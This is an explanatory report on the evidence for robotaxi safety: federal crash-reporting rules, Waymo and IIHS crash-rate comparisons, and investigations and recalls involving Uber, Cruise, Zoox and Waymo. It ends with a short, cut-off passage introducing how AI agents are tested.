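A federal exemption doesn't replace a state permit. For a vehicle without manual controls, the California DMV requires proof that the vehicle meets the federal standards or has an exemption from them. Zoox would still have to complete the test miles, describe its safety case and get the utilities commission's permission before charging passengers in San Francisco. In Phoenix or Austin, it could begin without a set number of test miles.

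## Crash rates after release

Once a fleet carries passengers, regulators can count its crashes. These counts reflect how people actually behave around the vehicles, which simulations and track tests can't guarantee. In the United States, the counting starts with crash reports that a federal order requires.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't avoid a report by switching the system off just before impact.

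A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or false reports.

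Earlier versions covered any contact that caused damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the new limits filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. NHTSA mainly wants to find defects, and minor bumps rarely help with that. But such bumps are evidence of how often other drivers misjudge a robotaxi.

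The order doesn't collect data on near misses or mileage. NHTSA calls it "an early-warning mechanism" and says it isn't designed for comparing companies. In May 2026 the agency decided to leave the order unchanged, and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and only Waymo regularly publishes detailed figures for its driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead used mileage that companies had filed with California. In San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise crashed considerably more often. The Cruise figures cover only about 750,000 miles, but they are a good reason not to assume that other companies' vehicles are as safe as Waymo's.

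### Waymo against human drivers

The most recent independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American auto insurers fund. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. IIHS paid for the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage data.

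For the human benchmark, the researchers divided the number of police-reported crashes in state databases by federal estimates of miles driven in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Then they read the reports on 736 automated-vehicle crashes from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

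| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle, mostly a risk at intersections | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The pedestrian and cyclist results are much less certain because they are based on one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. For either group, Waymo's true rate could be far below the human rate or well above it.

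Waymo itself reports a larger total, 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, in the same four areas plus Atlanta. Its researchers also start from police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads, but they adjust the human rate for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts alone and leave out any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

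| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

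Waymo employees designed this analysis, and Waymo paid for it. They used the same basic method in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the calculations. Waymo's figures cover five times as many miles as the IIHS study, so the results for pedestrians and cyclists are much clearer.

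### How much depends on the benchmark

Human drivers report injury crashes less consistently than robotaxi companies, which report almost all of them. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

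Location matters more. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues estimates that human drivers in the San Francisco area have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's estimate for human drivers is 6.71, about five times as high. Waymo adds unreported crashes and also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own current rate in the San Francisco area is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one.

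Neither study fully accounts for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo drives more at night, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

Robotaxis are also newer than the average car. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

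Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares severe crashes of driverless vehicles from all companies with a national sample of human crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the first figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't cover pedestrians, whose injuries seldom involve an airbag.

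Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the human rate, the 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet of human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage insufficient.

The software also changes while the miles accumulate. About four-fifths of Waymo's miles were driven after 2024, so the total mostly reflects recent versions, but it can't show that the latest one is safe. The fleet averages about 0.26 pedestrian injury crashes per 10 million miles. An update that made the cars five times as dangerous to pedestrians would raise the expected number to 1.3, and there would still be a 27% chance of seeing none over that distance. California's mileage minimums have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

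### Who misjudged whom

A crash total combines two different kinds of failure. The vehicle may wrongly predict what a person will do, for example that a cyclist will stop, or a person may wrongly expect the vehicle to do something, such as drive through a yellow light. Engineers can fix the first kind by improving the vehicle's predictions, but the second may require the vehicle to drive in a way that people find easier to anticipate.

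Researchers often start with which party struck the other, but the party that was struck can still have caused the crash. In the IIHS study, the automated vehicle struck the other party in 14% of the crashes serious enough to report, counting all companies and including supervised tests. It struck the cyclist in one of five crashes with cyclists, yet Teoh and colleagues judged it the main contributor, or possibly so, in three. The vehicle therefore probably or possibly caused at least two crashes in which it did not strike the cyclist.

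They had to make these judgments from descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang's results show that such descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle did the striking. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of these correctly. Its answers reflected the companies' framing, even though its instructions were to go by the points of contact.

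Jang also found that automated vehicles were often stationary when the crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated vehicles were stationary, against 6% of human-driven ones in the same position. Perhaps other drivers tried to pass a stopped robotaxi and misjudged the space. The robotaxi may also have stopped somewhere other drivers wouldn't expect, or stopped in time to make the crash less severe. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator needs data from the seconds before the crash, including the vehicle's prediction of what the other driver would do.

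### Rear-end crashes and unexpected braking

Rear-end collisions can become a larger share of crashes because other crashes become less common. They make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers, yet Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected of human drivers. The 58% share in California's reports from 2018 to 2022, which the California State Assembly briefing cites, therefore doesn't by itself show that the vehicles brake unexpectedly.

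It also matters which car was in front. For crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found:

| Waymo's role | Crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Got hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |

A careful vehicle among ordinary drivers would produce roughly this pattern. It can nearly eliminate its own failures to stop, but it has less control over whether the driver behind stops. If Waymo's cars often braked without warning, drivers behind them should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. The results don't suggest this, although the interval barely includes no difference.

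They don't show that unexpected braking is harmless either. A fleet that drove smoothly might have had eight such crashes instead of 13, and the rate can't show whether it would have. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated vehicle to be the main or possible main contributor in seven of 53 rear-end crashes, although it struck the other vehicle in only three. So in at least four, they thought an automated vehicle that was hit from behind may have been mainly responsible. Sudden braking is an obvious possible cause.

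Jang found no sign that automated vehicles were hit unusually often after stopping. They were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is weak reassurance, because a car hit while braking hard would not count as stationary.

The comparison leaves out some crashes caused by braking. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the two cars behind it hit each other but not the robotaxi, the company may have to report the crash under the federal order. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its rates because police data don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. The exclusion treats both sides of the comparison equally, but it hides a harm that an unpredictable vehicle would cause more often. Braking records would be better evidence than crashes, but California stops collecting them once a service is commercial.

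### How people adapt

A pedestrian who steps in front of an ordinary car takes the risk that the driver isn't looking. That risk is smaller with a robotaxi, because its sensors almost always monitor the road. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians who can rely on a car to yield will cross in front of it with little fear, and that automated vehicles may travel slowly in busy areas as a result.

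Field experiments partly support this. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car seat costume and filmed people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most encounters went smoothly, but problems arose when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross.

Drivers seem more willing to take advantage of automated cars. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a road test with a car that only appeared to drive itself. Drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and left less room after overtaking it. Both experiments staged brief encounters with an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, so they can't show how people behave after a year of seeing robotaxis every day.

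Even a small change in how people drive around robotaxis can make a forecast wrong. Suppose drivers waiting to turn across traffic usually want a gap of 5 s but accept 4 s in front of a robotaxi. If the robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph, it will be 13 m closer when they start to turn. Software trained on ordinary traffic would predict that many of them would wait, no matter how much of that traffic it was trained on.

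A company can retrain its software on encounters between people and its own vehicles, and Waymo has recorded many. But the new software will yield sooner, and people may respond by taking still smaller gaps, so the company needs to check its forecasts regularly against current behavior. In a new city, the company has no local encounters to learn from at first, and data from the first few months may mislead it if people start out wary of the cars and grow bolder later.

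### What a good record can excuse

The case for relying on crash records is that they measure the outcome that matters. A safety case can rest on a wrong assumption, and simulated pedestrians can be more cooperative than real ones, but 841 fewer injury crashes than expected are hard to explain away. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said, "On a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect technology, citing a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying a moderately better system early would prevent more harm than waiting for an excellent one.

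Others accept the numbers but not every conclusion people draw from them. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe", since the average driver is a lower standard than a careful one. Waymo itself says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough beforehand, and the crash data as a check afterwards.

The critics are right about known defects. Suppose a fault in Waymo's software caused five more injury crashes, all with children near schools. Its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%, and nobody reading the total would notice. The company could fix the fault and keep the other benefits, so a good average is no reason to leave it unfixed. Federal law also requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect, however well the rest of its fleet drives.

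It is less clear how well Waymo would do in a new city. Its injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five of its areas, well below the human benchmark for each, which suggests that much of its skill transfers. But Waymo chose those areas, and none of them gets much snow, so its 271 million miles include very few encounters with pedestrians who walk in the road because the sidewalk is icy.

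Crash rates in a new city are also unreliable until the vehicles have driven many miles there. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The early mileage was too low to justify stopping the service over two crashes, or expanding it if there had been none.

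## Crash investigations, recalls and restrictions

Crash rates show how often a fleet crashes, but not why. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes in the most detail, but unlike NHTSA and the states, it can only recommend changes.

### Tempe, March 2018

An Uber test vehicle was driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, at night when Elaine Herzberg walked a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg and what it expected:

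| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other object | Will stay still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Will continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Will stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Will move into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier movements to forecast its path. Herzberg had been walking steadily toward the car's lane for several seconds, but after each change the software forecast her path without that history. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because it could do so only near a crosswalk.

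When the software finally detected the danger, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and relied on the test driver to handle real emergencies. The driver had been looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

A car travelling at 45 mph can stop in time if it starts to respond about 1.9 s before it would reach a pedestrian, assuming a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s². Uber's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact, so the car had enough time to stop but did not respond soon enough.

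The NTSB named the distracted driver as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the same encounter to check the changes, the new version recognized a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled Herzberg's crossing, but it covers only one pedestrian, and Uber ran the simulation itself.

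### A bus that bends and a truck towed backwards

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was following an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle. Cruise's software predicted the rear section's movement by assuming it would follow the front section. That assumption is normally correct, but the rear section had blocked the robotaxi's view of the front. The software kept relying on its estimate of where the front was going, even though the robotaxi's sensors detected the rear slowing down. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, injuring no one.

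Cruise updated all 300 of its cars within two days and filed a recall with NHTSA in April. The company concluded from its own analysis that only articulated buses could trigger this error. NHTSA does not approve a software fix before a company installs it, so no outside body had to confirm that conclusion first.

That December, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the direction it was moving, and a Waymo robotaxi hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

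Nobody was hurt. Waymo developed and validated its own fix, installed it between December 20 and January 12, and recalled the earlier software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. Even if no Waymo has hit such a truck since, that is weak evidence that the fix works, because the cars rarely encounter one.

The second collision is more troubling than the first. Two human drivers are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a rare scene that lasts for an hour can cause several failures.

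### Zoox and the car that stopped

In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas was travelling at more than 40 mph when another car approached its lane slowly from the side. Zoox's software predicted that the car would keep coming, so the robotaxi slowed and steered away from the car's predicted position. The other driver stopped instead, and the robotaxi hit the car despite braking hard.

Zoox paused its driverless service, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles in May. In the recall, Zoox described the defect narrowly, as a wrong prediction about a car that approaches slowly from the side and then stops while the robotaxi is moving at more than 40 mph. Testers can repeat that precise scenario. But drivers often creep forward and stop, and the robotaxi could presumably make the same wrong prediction at 35 mph without crashing, because it would have more time to recover.

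### The pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian and classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was designed to pull over after a side collision so that it wouldn't block traffic, and it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it did so.

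Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to review the crash, noted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but it was dangerous here because the car had located a person incorrectly. Better predictions of how people move would therefore not have been enough.

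California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because of how the company had described the crash. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging. But lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection interrupted it, and that nobody then mentioned the dragging. Either way, Cruise didn't tell the DMV the most important fact for deciding whether the cars were safe.

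Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and paid a $1.5 million penalty for this in 2024. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Recalls and safety cases both depend on what the company tells the authority, so false or incomplete reports undermine the rest of the evidence.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay where they were after such a crash. The company never regained its California permit to operate without a driver, so it never tested the fix in driverless service there.

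Zoox had a similar problem in May 2025, when a person on an electric scooter ran into one of its robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi started moving again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox issued another recall to keep its vehicles still when someone may be very close. Cruise had described the danger in its recall 18 months earlier, but a recall binds only the company that files it.

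### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA.

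The change to the forecast caused a problem only because another part of the software acted on it. A test that compared forecasts with recorded traffic might well have missed the problem, since the new method could have been more accurate on average. California's rules wouldn't have required new test miles for the update.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated every car between November 5 and November 17. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then or soon after. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. The district wrote that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve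 the problem.

On November 24, Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pickup and drop-off times, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December but declined to suspend service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

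The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. One of these incidents, on January 12, had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

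Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers understandable, but the Waymo had correctly stopped and would presumably have remained stopped if the assistant had given the right answer. The software update couldn't have prevented a person from misreading the scene.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed what the recall didn't.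 NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

Waymo and NHTSA also counted different things. In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations that it attributed to the one software behavior, the last on November 14. NHTSA looked at cars passing stopped buses for any reason. Waymo may have fixed the behavior it described while its cars kept passing stopped buses for other reasons.

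### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV toward an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The public record doesn't show what the car had predicted about anyone who might be behind the SUV.

Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It defended the car by citing a driver model, in which a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo makes this kind of comparison with its reference driver, which starts at the automated car's own speed.

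That starting speed matters a great deal. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount for each meter it travels. On Waymo's figures, the car had enough room to stop from a speed of

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been travelling about 1 mph slower at the point where it began to brake, it would have stopped just short of the child. The model driver, who responds later, would have had enough room to stop from √(17² − 14²) ≈ 9.6 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, when the child might have been somewhere else, so these numbers don't show exactly what would have happened. They still show that a small change in approach speed could have mattered as much as the car's faster response.

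Waymo's comparison is fair evidence that its car brakes sooner than a person would. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), however, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before it braked, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation also covers the car's compliance with speed limits and what it did after the impact.

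Double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time are a strong sign that a child may run out, and many careful parents would drive past them at 10 mph, though with hindsight one can always name a speed that would have been low enough. The NTSB has opened its own investigation. In late November 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported no findings from either agency.

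### Driving into freeway work zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, as saying that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

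Waymo stopped its freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It gives two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes gave so much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards that a car could enter the closed lane. The update was meant to correct both errors and to slow the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged for more help from remote assistants.

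By June 29, every driverless car had the update. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

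California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11, using its new power to restrict a permit without withdrawing it. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that incursions into closed lanes had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the incidents of May 18. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, which means its crash rates don't include them.

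On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. As of November 30, it had no final fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways, and the ban was still in place.

### A cone does not change its mind

In the work-zone failures, the car had to recognize that cones closed a lane and give that enough weight. Unlike in the Las Vegas and Tempe crashes, it didn't have to predict how anything would move. This should be easier to test than a response to pedestrians, because a developer can set up cones on a track the same way every time. That makes the repeated failures harder to excuse, although real closures vary a lot and signs may be missing or misplaced.

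Mispredicting people can still make the outcome worse. A car inside a closed lane may meet workers who don't look for traffic because they believe the cones keep it out. A forecast based on how pedestrians behave beside an open road could be quite wrong about these workers.

The police traffic break on Interstate 280 falls somewhere in between. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes officers holding traffic to clear debris. The Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. The car could detect the patrol cars and the space beside them, but it apparently didn't recognize the officers' purpose, from which it could have inferred that the space was off limits and that they would move to block it.

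Waymo's other recall of November 19 concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Waymo finished the update on November 6. It is unclear from the filing's summary why losing sight of the officer led to a crash, but a human driver would usually remember the last instruction and assume the officer was still there.

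### What would lift the freeway ban

The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold that Waymo must meet.

Waymo can gather some of that evidence through supervised driving. The ban applies to its permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), and the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026).

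Eight incidents in the 37 days to November 6 is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent and the fleet drove as much as before, there would be only a 5% chance of 14 days without an incident under the old software, so a gap that long would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen. By the same standard, showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old level would take about 140 days without an incident.

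In practice it would take longer, because the incidents come in clusters. Seven cars entered a closed lane in the Bay Area on one day, and five entered closures in Phoenix on another. If every Waymo that passes a confusing closure makes the same mistake, the useful number is how many different closures the cars have handled. A test fleet also covers fewer miles than a commercial one. The incidents in the new recall documents begin about two months after rides resumed, so a few weeks without an incident shouldn't reassure Waymo or the DMV much.

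A better submission would list every closure the test cars encountered, how they responded, and each time the specialist took over. It would cover closures at night, closures with missing signs and police traffic breaks, and the DMV could choose some of the closures itself. Waymo would also need to explain why its June fix failed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a good result reflects better software or easier roads.

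### Why incident counts are not rates

Investigations are very good at finding what caused a failure. Crash totals alone wouldn't have revealed that Uber's software discarded an object's history when it changed the object's label, or that two of Waymo's rules about buses conflicted. Other developers can turn these findings into tests, for instance by changing an object's label halfway through a simulated crossing and checking whether the system keeps its forecast of the object's path.

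The cases can't show how common such errors are. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them, so the district had good records. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations when Austin's had recorded 19, but the cities may have had different numbers of cars, buses and cameras, so the counts don't show that Waymo drove worse in Austin. Waymo's recall report doesn't include how many stopped buses its cars encountered, so readers can't work out from it whether the cars passed one bus in 50 or one in 5,000.

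The mix of companies in these cases is also misleading. Waymo appears in most of the recent ones partly because it has by far the most driverless cars on American roads and partly because cities and reporters watch it closely. A company with 20 cars could have software ten times worse and never be investigated.

### What a software recall proves

A recall once meant that owners took their cars to a dealer for a new part, and many never did. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and can update every car within days. In several of these cases, the company had finished the repair before it filed the recall:

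| Waymo recall | Vehicles | Fix installed | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | December 2023 to January 2024 | February 2024 |
| School buses | 3,067 | November 5–17, 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | June 16–29, 2026 | June 17, 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None by November 30, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |

The delay can be much longer. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 systems because they could hit gates and chains, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software from before a November 2024 release. The recall became public about half a year after that release.

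Filing a recall is still useful because the company must describe the defect on the public record, where a school district or a competitor can read it. NHTSA also requires some account of the remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads in 2026 and had only interim limits to offer, NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the actual fix. Until a fix is ready, restricting where the cars drive is often the most reliable remedy, because it doesn't depend on the software improving.

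In a recall, the company defines the defect, finds the cause, writes the fix and decides that it works. NHTSA mainly checks afterwards, and it opened its query into the school-bus fix almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix. A recall therefore shows that a company has changed its software in response to a particular problem, but it doesn't prove that the whole class of error has gone. More of the same behavior followed both the school-bus and work-zone recalls.

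In the system's defense, no test can prove that an error will never recur, and requiring such proof before cars could drive would delay useful repairs. Waymo's quick update probably prevented some violations, even if it didn't prevent all. But the recall process is weak because it doesn't require the company to show how well the fix worked on the road.

For common situations, that would be easy. Suppose NHTSA defined the defect as passing a stopped school bus for any reason, including a remote assistant's mistake. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. If each of 3,000 robotaxis met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would have that many encounters in one school week. Districts with cameras on their buses could check the company's count.

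## How AI agents are tested with people

AI agents also have to predict people, mostly from what people write or say. Some agents serve a company's customers. OpenAI, for example, sells companies an agent called Presence, and each company decides what its agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

Other agents work for the customer, such as Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago. The Dot checks the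 store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

Agents like these have to predict what the user meant, what the other party will accept and who may try to exploit them:

| Agent | What the user meant | What the other party will accept | Who may exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent claiming a refund | Whether the owner wants a dispute with the store over $300 | Whether the store will match this price | A fake store page that asks for card details |
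| Booking agent | Whether "the cheapest flight" includes one at 5 a.m. | Whether the hotel will hold a room without a deposit | Someone advertising a room that doesn't exist |
| Customer-service agent | Whether "cancel it" means one item or the whole order | Whether the customer will take store credit | A caller pretending to own the account |

An agent can often ask instead of guessing, which a car usually can't. But asking has drawbacks, as braking does. An agent that asked about every detail would leave its owner doing most of the work, and an owner who gets 50 approval requests a day may stop reading them.

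### A lost wallet, step by step

The customer-service company Sierra released τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of such agents, in June 2024. The current version, from March 2026, adds banking and voice calls, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe the banking part, which has 97 tasks. A test works like this:

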